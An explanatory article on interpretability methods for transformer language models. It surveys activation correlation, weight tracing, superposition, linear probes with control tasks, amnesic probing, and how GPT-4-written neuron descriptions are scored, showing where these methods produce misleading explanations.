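# Activation correlation and weight tracing in large transformers, and why their explanations become unreliable

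## Transformers and the two ways of reading them

A transformer is the neural network behind most current language models, including ChatGPT and Claude. It takes in text and computes a score for every candidate continuation. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, which are learned in training rather than written by hand. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how the weights turn a given text into a given prediction. Their two main approaches are activation correlation, which explains an internal unit by the inputs that make it respond, and weight tracing, which follows the weights along paths from input to output. Both require some knowledge of the network's parts.

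### The path of one token

Transformers work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a text ends in the token "Barack", the network looks up that token's embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) learned in training. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) reports that this vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

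Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron). If x is the residual stream at "Barack" on entering a layer, the vector that leaves the layer is

x_new = x + Attn(x) + MLP(x + Attn(x))

where Attn also draws on the vectors at earlier positions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update in an equivalent form. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling of the vector before each block, which analysts usually absorb into the neighbouring weights.

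Attention is the only operation that moves information between positions. An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel. For the current position i, a head gives each position j up to and including i a share a_ij. The shares are positive and sum to one, and their sizes depend on how well a query vector from position i matches a key vector from position j. The head then adds to the residual stream at position i the sum

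Σ_j a_ij W_O W_V x_j

The attention shares determine where a head's information comes from, and the matrix product W_O W_V determines what the head copies and in what form it arrives. When processing "Barack", for example, a head might give most of its attention to an earlier "President" and copy information about politics. The network recomputes the shares for every text, but the matrices are fixed.

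The MLP block handles each position separately. It consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions. Every neuron has a vector of input weights, w_in, and a vector of output weights, w_out. It takes the dot product of w_in with the residual stream, a single number that is large when the two vectors point the same way, and passes the result through a nonlinear function g:

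n = g(w_in · x)

The number n is the neuron's activation, and the neuron adds n times w_out to the stream. A common choice for g is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU neuron therefore contributes nothing unless the stream matches its input weights.

After the last layer, the network multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix W_U. This gives one logit for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Because the blocks only add to the stream, the logit of "Obama" is a sum with one term for the original embedding, one for each head and one for each neuron. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) derives this decomposition step by step, and much of weight tracing relies on it. The embedding's term goes from the input token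 to the logits without passing through any layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues observed that this direct path often seems to carry pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama", which no general rule of grammar would predict.

### Why people still call it a black box

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) distinguishes two kinds of black box: proprietary models, which outsiders may not be able to examine, and models too complicated for a human to comprehend. A commercial chatbot can be both. A transformer whose weights are on a researcher's disk is a black box only because of its complexity, since the researcher can print every weight and record every activation. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) similarly argues that nothing blocks the view inside a machine learning system, but that its developers chose only the architecture and the learning procedure,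 and have limited influence on how it solves its problem.

In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compare a network's weights to a compiled computer program. An engineer can read every instruction in such a program and still not know what the value in a given register represents. They say the difficulty with neural networks is also in working out what the numbers represent, since observing them is easy.

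If we rotate the residual stream and rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the entries of every vector in the stream change, but the network's outputs stay the same on every input. A single entry therefore has no meaning of its own. Neurons are better candidates for a meaning, because the function g acts on each of them separately, so a general rotation would change the network's behaviour. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls such a set of axes a privileged basis. Single neurons in a privileged basis may represent something recognisable, but they need not.

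### What a unit responds to and what it is connected to

Activation correlation uses data to find what a unit in the network responds to. A researcher runs the network over many texts, records the unit's activation, and either looks for what the texts with the highest values have in common or computes how strongly the activation correlates with a label, such as "this text is in French". The unit can be a neuron or a direction in the residual stream. A direction's activation is its dot product with the stream.

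Weight tracing, in its pure form, uses the weights alone to find what a unit is connected to, and needs no texts. For a neuron with output weights w_out, the product W_U w_out gives the amount the neuron adds directly to each logit per unit of activation. For a neuron in a later layer with input weights w_in, the dot product w_in · w_out gives the direct linear effect of the earlier neuron on the later one, however many layers lie between them. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights. A researcher who follows them from unit to unit can assemble a circuit, which *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines as a set of features and the weighted edges between them.

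Neither answer establishes what the unit is used for. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. One feature activates mainly on sentences about finance and competitive business, and it promotes words about war. A researcher who saw only the sentences would label it "business competition", while one who saw only the promoted words would take it for a military feature. The inputs and outputs together suggest that it promotes "war" in commercial and social settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" or "culture war".

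Even the combined label is a conjecture about how the network uses the feature. Business articles contain many sentences where "war" is not a plausible next word, and a push towards it may change nothing in those sentences. Other heads and neurons add to the same logits and can outweigh the feature's contribution. Testing whether the network relies on the feature requires changing its activation and observing the effect on the output.

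The mismatch between inputs and outputs is common. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested features and neurons from GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Gemma-2 2B and two versions of Llama-3.1 8B. Descriptions drawn from activating inputs were usually better at predicting what triggers a unit, while those drawn from its outputs were generally better at capturing how amplifying the unit changes the model's text. The gaps reached 15 to 30 percent. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) proposes measuring the overlap for a single feature as the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are also among the tokens its direction promotes most. A feature that fires on the names of weekdays and also promotes them would score close to one, while the business-and-war feature would presumably score close to zero.

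### Three features in two dimensions

A neuron is harder to label when it is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, such as French text and computer code. Elhage, Hume and colleagues remark that neurons in large language models rarely seem to correspond to one clean feature. They propose that this is because of superposition, in which a model stores more features than there are dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions.

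A plane is enough to show the geometry. It has room for two perpendicular directions, but suppose a network has to store three features: French text, computer code and dates. It can place them at 120 degrees to one another, each with length one:

French = (1, 0)
code = (−½, √3/2)
dates = (−½, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two of these directions is −½. Suppose the two coordinates are two neurons. The first neuron's activation goes up for French and down for both code and dates. The second's goes up for code, down for dates, and doesn't change for French. Both neurons are polysemantic, although the three features are distinct.

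A later layer might still be able to separate the features by taking the dot product of the activation vector with each feature's direction and setting negative results to zero, as ReLU does.

| Features present | Activation vector | Dot products with French, code, dates | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and code | (½, √3/2) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
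| French, code and dates | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, the recovery is exact. With two, the correct features appear at half strength. With all three at equal strength, the directions cancel. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that no decoder could then distinguish the result from a text with none of the features. The arrangement is useful only if the features seldom occur together. Elhage, Hume and colleagues found that small ReLU networks trained on artificial data with rarely active features learn triangles of this sort, as well as pentagons and other regular figures.

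More dimensions make the overlaps gentler. For d directions of length one in m dimensions, where d is larger than m, the largest overlap between any two must be at least

√((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

For three directions in a plane, this floor is ½, so the triangle is already the best possible arrangement. For 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, it drops to about 0.03. The total interference is larger in that case, since the squared overlaps of one feature with all the others add up to at least 9 on average, against ½ in the triangle. But it is spread across so many features that a handful of active ones disturb one another very little.

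A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two perpendicular feature directions rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons. Each neuron responds to both features, but the features don't interfere with each other because their directions are still perpendicular. Barez and colleagues treat superposition in large language models as an unproven hypothesis, and cite work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

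If the hypothesis is right, it complicates both approaches. Activation correlation on single neurons will keep finding mixtures of features, which is why many researchers now use sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. The overlaps also affect weight tracing, because two features that share dimensions can have a large virtual weight between them that serves no purpose. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) shows an example in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters.

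### What a reliable explanation has to do

Either approach can produce a label that is wrong about how the model uses a feature, so an explanation should pass tests that were not used to produce it. First, it should hold on new inputs. For example, a label such as "war in commercial settings" that was derived from newspaper articles should also predict when the feature activates in forum posts. For explanations meant to help people, Barez and colleagues suggest asking people to predict the model's behaviour on unseen inputs, with and without the explanation, and reporting the difference in accuracy.

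An explanation should also predict the effect of interventions. Amplifying the feature should make "war" more likely after "trade", and ablation, which means removing a unit or fixing its value, should make it less likely. Let M be a measure of the behaviour, such as the logit of "war". For a given input, a unit's effect is M for the intact network minus M for the network with that unit's activation replaced. Barez and colleagues correlate these effects, over many inputs, with the importance the explanation assigned to the unit. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on six levels. The claim that a feature can be decoded from the activations is near the bottom. The top level requires an account that predicts the outcomes of changes it was not fitted to, both inside the network and in its behaviour.

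Passing a test means little if an empty explanation would pass it too, so researchers compare results with a null model, a case in which there is nothing learned to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found regions predictive of social emotions in a dead fish. The paper reports a similar experiment on BERT, an early transformer language model, with its weights set at random so that it had learned nothing. It compares the model's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews with whether each sentence was positive or negative. Many correlations were nominally significant, and a simple classifier trained on the activations reached nontrivial accuracy under cross-validation, that is, on sentences held back from its training.

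In that example, a standard correction for testing many correlations at once removes the false findings. The paper describes harder cases, in which an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than a random network would give. For these it recommends running the same method on a network with the same architecture and random weights, or on shuffled labels or randomly rotated activations, and checking whether the real result stands out. Twenty such runs are enough to reach a p-value of 1/21, just under the customary 0.05.

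Interventions need null models as well, because pushing a network's activations in almost any direction may change its output. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) puts two null directions through the same estimation and intervention procedure as the real direction. One is a random direction with the same statistical spread as the network's activations, which checks whether any typical direction would move the output. The other, which was the stricter test, comes from refitting the procedure to shuffled labels to check whether the fitting alone could create the effect.

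## Labelling neurons and directions by the inputs that activate them

In the simplest form of activation correlation, a researcher sorts a collection of texts by how strongly they activate a unit, reads the top ten, and writes down what they have in common.

### What a top-ten list leaves out

Current tools still work this way, although a language model now usually writes the label. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes two versions. The descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, appear to come from the few texts that activate a feature most, with each token's activation rescaled to a fixed range such as 0 to 10. MaxAct* stores a feature's 1,000 highest activations and draws 15 at random. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies the general procedure to all 352,256 MLP neurons of LLaVA 1.5 7B, a model that takes images and text, and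 keeps, from 23,000 image-text pairs, the 50 that activate each neuron most.

Each step discards information. A researcher who uses a collection of novels can't discover that a neuron responds to Python code. Each text has one activation per token, and the researcher usually keeps only the highest, or the one at a fixed position. The sorted list gives only the order of the texts, so a reader can't tell whether the tenth text activates the neuron much more than the thousandth does. Keeping only the top ten removes nearly all the texts, since ten sentences are 0.006 percent of the 164,246 in one collection discussed below. The texts with the lowest activations are lost too, although a direction in the residual stream can take large negative values that later layers respond to. Any ten sentences share many properties, such as topic, length, punctuation or grammatical form, and the label records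 whichever one the reader noticed.

The procedure also does not measure a unit's effect on the rest of the network. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, found an extreme case in image networks using feature visualisation, a related method that synthesises an image to activate a unit as strongly as possible. In ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, 156 channels (0.69 percent) had zero activation on every training image, yet their synthetic images looked just as meaningful as those for working channels. Geirhos and colleagues compare this with an older neuroscience result, in which units that looked like edge detectors turned out to detect whether a shaded surface was convex or concave. The earlier researchers discovered this only by examining the units' outgoing connections.

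### The BERT illusion

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested how much a label depends on the text collection. They ran BERT-base, a model with about 110 million parameters, on 624,712 sentences from four collections: 164,246 from questions on Quora, 58,645 from Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, 203,736 from a random sample of Wikipedia and 198,085 from online novels. For each sentence, they took the final-layer vector at the special token that starts every BERT input. They called each of the vector's 768 coordinates a neuron.

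The sentences that most activated neuron 221 followed a different pattern in each collection, so a researcher with only one collection would have had a convincing label and no reason to doubt it. On the Quora questions, the top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. On the Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described an event, such as stadium talks involving Everton in 2006 or a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. On the novels, the neuron seemed to respond to people taking things out of pockets and cases, such as a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

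To see how common this was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the ten sentences that most activated a neuron, the ten that most activated a random direction, or ten drawn at random from the collection. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-ranked or random. Two people judged each set.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
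|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns also changed between collections, and each neuron had about 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Each collection had only five to eight neuron sets. By a standard calculation, 20 out of 25 is compatible with a true rate of about 61 to 91 percent. The range for random sentences is about 6 to 31 percent, so the difference between top-ranked and random sentences holds despite the small samples. The study is too small to detect a modest difference between neurons and random directions.

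The "neurons" in this study are entries of the residual stream, not MLP neurons, so there was little reason to expect each one to represent something. This makes the equal rates for neurons and random directions less surprising. The result is a strong reason for caution about labels read off the residual stream, but it is weaker evidence about MLP neurons, which the study did not test.

### Why a random direction shows a pattern

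Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. The first is that the collections occupy different regions of the space of activations. A simple linear classifier could predict a sentence's collection from its vector, with high accuracy for most collections. The Quora sentences farthest along a direction therefore lie in a different part of the space from the sentences from novels that are farthest along it, and the two groups may have nothing in common.

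The second cause explains why there is any pattern to find. BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together. Let v be a direction of length one, s the sentence with the highest activation along it, and s′ any other sentence. Their activations can differ by no more than the distance between them:

|v · s − v · s′| ≤ ‖s − s′‖

A close neighbour of the top sentence must therefore also score near the top, whatever direction the researcher picked. If the top sentence is about a song, its neighbours probably are too, and the list makes the direction look like a song detector.

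The researchers tested this by comparing the top ten sentences' similarity to one another with their similarity to their nearest neighbours in the full space. The two distributions overlapped more for directions with a pattern than for those without one (0.026 against 0.010, where 1 means identical). The difference was statistically significant, but both overlaps are close to zero. The test supports the explanation but does not show that it accounts for most of the patterns.

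The third cause is the annotators, who differed widely in how readily they saw patterns. One found 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another found 23 in 24. At least one of the two annotators reported a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets.

A few unusual sentences made the illusion worse. A single Quora question about a Dr. Dre lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most remote 1 percent of Quora sentences filled 48 percent of all top-ten places. But the illusion remained after the researchers left out the most remote 10 percent.

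The same study found some directions with a stable meaning. The researchers divided the sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Chance would produce a steady trend for 1.7 percent of neuron-word pairs. The observed rate was 23 to 30 percent within a single collection of sentences, and 1.9 percent of pairs showed a steady trend in all four collections. Chance would almost never produce that agreement, so some directions do track a word's frequency in general. These trends emerged from the whole range of activations, so a top-ten list could easily have missed them.

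### Several collections and the whole activation range

The obvious remedy is to repeat the labelling on other texts. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) did this for sparse autoencoder features from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, using four text collections: the Pile, which is itself a mixture, general web text, Wikipedia and computer code. Each label was scored by how well another language model could predict the feature's activations from it. With one scoring method, the average score for Pythia-160M stayed between 0.567 and 0.705 on all four collections, but the ranking of features changed between collections. By the same method, the ten best features on the Pile and the ten best on web text overlapped only 0.68 times as much as two random selections would, in both models.

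Such a change isn't necessarily an error. As van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge, a feature that responds to Wikipedia's style may have nothing to respond to in computer code. But the Pile and general web text are similar enough that specialisation is a poor explanation for the change. Even a new random draw of examples from the same collection reduced agreement on the top features to about chance level under three of the four scoring methods. Testing a label on a second collection can expose a bad one, and redrawing examples from the first collection shows how much of the disagreement is noise.

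The label also depends on which examples are chosen from a collection. In a review of earlier work, van der Ben and colleagues report that labels based only on the top examples are short and specific but miss much of what activates a feature. Random draws from all activating texts cover more contexts. Drawing examples from every level of activation can make the label too broad. Adding texts that do not activate the feature makes the label less specific but better at covering the cases where it does.

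Checking a label against the whole range is expensive because a typical neuron responds little or not at all to most inputs, so raters given a uniform sample waste most of their time. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) cut the cost about thirtyfold for vision models by using importance sampling, which means showing raters the most informative inputs more often and correcting for the uneven sampling when computing the score.

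Even a sample from the whole range of positive activations leaves out texts that fit the label but do not activate the feature. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such texts using features from Gemma 2 2B. They gave a language model 15 activating texts for each feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with a high interpretability score, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges rated 79 percent of the new texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, close to the 83 percent for genuine activating texts.

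These 82 features are only 6 percent of the well-labelled ones, so most labels passed. But Tian and colleagues had already excluded rare features and those that stopped responding when a text was shortened, which probably favours simple features. The exceptions could be serious for a safety monitor. A feature with ten clear examples of harmful requests might fail to activate on most other harmful requests, and its top examples would not reveal this.

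### Linear probes

A top-ten list starts with a unit and looks for a label. A linear probe starts with a label and looks for a direction. The researcher collects activation vectors h, marks each one with a property of the text, such as whether the word is a noun, and fits a classifier

p(noun) = σ(w · h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the direction w and the constant b, and leaves the network itself alone. If the probe is accurate on words held back from its training, the activations contain information about nouns in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

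An accurate probe for a property does not show that the network uses that property. Suppose later layers depend on the activation vector h only through Rh, where R is a matrix. If a direction w satisfies Rw = 0, adding any multiple of w to h does not change the output, but a probe along w could still be perfectly accurate. The network might have computed the property for an earlier step, or the property might be correlated with something the network does use.

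Another problem with probes is that a powerful enough classifier can itself learn to compute the answer from simpler information in the activations, such as the identity of the word.

### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorising words. Its control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label from the 45 part-of-speech tags, so every occurrence of "dog" might be labelled a determiner. Nothing in a language model's training depends on these labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its label. The measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

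They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, with about 94 million parameters.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The first two probes predict grammatical labels equally well, but the larger one also predicts meaningless labels almost as well. Its 97.3 percent accuracy on grammar is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to ten removed much of its capacity to memorise and lowered its grammar accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point.

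Control tasks can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe is more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to decode there, so the higher accuracy may not mean that the first layer represents grammar better.

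*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels reflects only the probe, because the activations also have to make word identity available. The paper reports a probe that works by prompting the language model and reaches 74.48 percent on random tags. That result would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but another test in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion.

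*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity at every stage of training, in both models tested, when probes had to predict how far a word is from the one it depends on grammatically, or how deep it lies in the sentence structure. The probes did better on the random labels than on the real ones because word identity was easier to read than syntax. Low selectivity on a task that depends on a word's context does not mean that the information is absent. For such tasks, a researcher can instead make sure that no word appears in both the training and the test data. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) does this for probes that count characters, since a probe can't have memorised the counts for words it has never seen.

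Recent work on larger models suggests that such checks are still needed. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) covers base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Gemma-2 and Mistral. In 591 cases, a probe's top ten guesses included the right answer at least 95 percent of the time on its training data. On test data, the top ten still included the right answer at least half the time for 165 of these probes, but less than 10 percent of the time for the other 426, so nearly three quarters of the apparent successes were memorisation.

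Other probes pass demanding controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that predict which activations from the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B lead to success on a question. A probe could score well just by recognising an activation's position in the reasoning, because some positions succeed more often than others. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random success above a random failure.

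### Removing the information

A control task makes it more credible that the information is in the activations. To find out whether the network uses it, a researcher can remove it and see whether the network gets worse at its job. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT-base. They trained a linear probe for a property and deleted the directions it used. For a single direction w of length one, the deletion is

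h′ = h − (h · w) w

They then trained a new probe on what remained, deleted its directions too, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted words with about 94 percent accuracy.

| Property | Directions deleted (of 768) | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after deletion | After random deletion |
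|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for always guessing the most common answer. Yet deleting this information did no harm. Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from deletion, although six is too few for a precise estimate.

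The phrase result applies only to the final layer, in a setting where BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, deleting information about phrase starts lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7 to 56.9 percent, and deletions in some middle layers had larger effects. BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and merely carry them through to the final one.

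The first row of the table shows a weakness in the method. Deleting 738 of 768 directions leaves very little of the vector, and even random deletion on this scale ruined the model. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for the three grammatical properties and found that random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion for two of them. By the method's standard, there was therefore no evidence that BERT used those two properties.

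Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then tried two more precise ways of removing information. Mean projection deletes one direction per label, the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for all the others. LEACE deletes just as few directions and is mathematically guaranteed to remove everything a linear probe could use. For fine parts of speech, mean projection needed 45 projections, compared with 765 for the original method. Word accuracy fell from 94.1 percent to 65.4 with mean projection and 71.0 with LEACE, while the matching random deletions left it at about 94. The results for the other two properties led to the same conclusion, so BERT does seem to rely on all three. They had no data for phrase boundaries, so the original study's most striking finding has not been tested with the better methods.

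It is also a mistake to delete too little, as many researchers do when they remove only the one direction their probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) explains why with a two-coordinate example. Suppose the network writes a value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe happens to read the first copy. Deleting that coordinate gives (0, y). The old probe stops working, but a new probe can read y from the second copy. Performance collapses if the next layer reads the first copy and stays the same if it reads the second, so neither result shows whether the network's performance depends on y.

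Jiang found this pattern in small networks trained on tasks such as tracking the nesting depth of brackets. After Jiang deleted one direction, a newly trained probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 cases. Jiang also deleted whole subspaces in two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M (which isn't a transformer), until no linear probe worked. Their relative accuracy on the task fell by 0.71 and 0.89, compared with less than 0.03 when Jiang deleted random subspaces of the same size. Most of the models' accuracy on the task therefore depended on representations that had looked irrelevant under the one-direction test. Probes also worked best several layers after the layer where deletion did the most damage, so a researcher who looks for the most readable layer may choose the wrong one.

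All of these removal methods erase only what a linear probe can read, and a network may store a property in a nonlinear form that survives. Barez and colleagues list precise removal among the method's assumptions, and note that activation patching provides a complementary test of whether the information is sufficient to produce the behaviour.

### Neurons selected by a probe

A probe can also pick out individual neurons. If its training penalises every non-zero weight, it relies on a few neurons, and researchers have described such sets as the places where a model stores a skill or a fact. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested one such claim in several ways, about neurons that signal a made-up answer. They had Gemma 3 4B answer each question ten times and kept the questions it got right all ten times or wrong all ten times. From 348,160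 neurons, the probe chose between four and ten for each of three question sets.

The chosen neurons worked as detectors, with an AUROC of 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.81 on general trivia, though only 0.63 on questions from web searches. But 19 of the 22 neurons examined had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with a neuron the probe had not chosen. When several neurons carry nearly the same signal, a probe of this kind selects one more or less arbitrarily. Retraining the probe on resampled data produced noticeably different sets of neurons, and no neuron appeared in the sets for all three kinds of question.

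Cavus and colleagues also switched the neurons off. Accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6 to 47.2 percent, which they count as a real causal effect. But switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered accuracy to 48.2 percent, so switching off the chosen neurons lowered it by only about one percentage point more.

Highly selective units can even affect the model's output less than less selective ones. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to supply the recipient's name. Some sparse autoencoder features responded strongly to one particular name. Ablating one of them lowered the relevant logit difference, which averaged 3.73 in the intact model, by 0.7. When fifteen were ablated at once, the model still preferred the right name in 98 percent of the sentences.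 Among these features, those that responded more exclusively to their name tended to have smaller causal effects (r = −0.56).

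## Written neuron descriptions and their correlation scores

GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, has 307,200 MLP neurons. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang et al., 2024) reports that a human expert needs about 3.6 minutes to describe one. At that rate, describing them all would take roughly nine working years. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to describe the neurons instead. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activations from its description, and the paper scored the description by the accuracy of those predictions.

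### Explain, simulate, score

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes OpenAI's method. To describe the neurons in GPT-2 XL, the OpenAI team ran the model on 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens from its training data. For each neuron, they showed GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, with a number next to every token giving the neuron's activation, and GPT-4 wrote a short description such as "color-related words".

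GPT-4 then acted as a simulator. It read the description and some new excerpts, without the activations, and predicted every token's activation on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between the actual activations a and the predictions p, over all tokens of all test excerpts together:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)² )

where ā and p̄ are averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and 0 means that they have no linear relation to them. Halving every prediction leaves the score unchanged.

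Because a few random excerpts may contain no activity to predict, the team tested each description on five top-activating excerpts and five random ones.

OpenAI reported that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, with an average score of 0.151. Over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but OpenAI called most of these neurons "not very interesting". Scores rose when GPT-4 revised its descriptions after looking for counterexamples and when a more capable model wrote them, but GPT-4 still did worse than people.

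Scores were lower for larger subject models. Lecture notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the scores as plummeting with subject size. OpenAI suggested that later layers might be harder to describe. Lee and colleagues' results for GPT-2 XL fit this suggestion, since its 1,000 best-described neurons, with scores from 0.83 to 0.98, are mostly in the first few of its 48 layers.

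A low score can mean that the description is bad, that the simulator used it badly, or that the neuron has no short description. One of the OpenAI experiments suggests that scores depend heavily on the choice of unit. The team started with random directions in layer 10. GPT-4 described each direction and simulated its activations, then the team adjusted the direction to correlate better with the simulation, and they repeated these two steps. The resulting directions averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. But the search favors directions that are easy to describe, whether or not GPT-2 uses them, and work on the BERT illusion had already shown that even random directions can appear meaningful.

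### A perfect score for 1 percent of the firings

Suppose that, in a text of a million tokens, a neuron has an activation of 10 on 200 German words, 4 on 20,000 numerals, and 0 on everything else. The 20 tokens with the highest activations are all German words, so someone who sees only these will write the description "German words", even though German words make up only about 1 percent of the tokens that activate the neuron.

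Let the simulator predict 10 for every token that fits the description and 0 for the rest. If the test consists of the top 20 tokens and 980 silent ones, the predictions are exactly right and the score is 1. For the whole text, the correlation works out as

r = (m − ā)/s · √( q / (1 − q) )

where q is the share of tokens that fit the description, m is the neuron's average activation on them, and ā and s are the mean and standard deviation of its activation over the whole text. Here ā is 0.082 and s is 0.577. For "German words", m is 10 and q is 0.0002, which gives a correlation of about 0.24. For "numerals", m is 4 and q is 0.02, which gives 0.97.

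| Description | Top 20 and 980 silent tokens | Top 20 and 980 random tokens | All million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "German words" | 1 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| "Numerals" | undefined | 0.35 | 0.97 |

The middle column resembles the test that OpenAI used. About 20 of the 980 random tokens are numerals, so the test contains evidence against "German words", but that description's score falls only to 0.93. The test ranks the two descriptions in the wrong order, even though numerals account for 98 percent of the neuron's total activation and therefore 98 percent of what it adds to the residual stream.

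The ideal description, "German words strongly, numerals weakly", would score 1 on every test, but a describer could write it only after seeing examples from the middle of the activation range.

### Testing the best descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined 300 of the most successful OpenAI descriptions, drawn at random from about 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8. They treated each one as a claim that the neuron activates on all text that fits the description and on nothing else.

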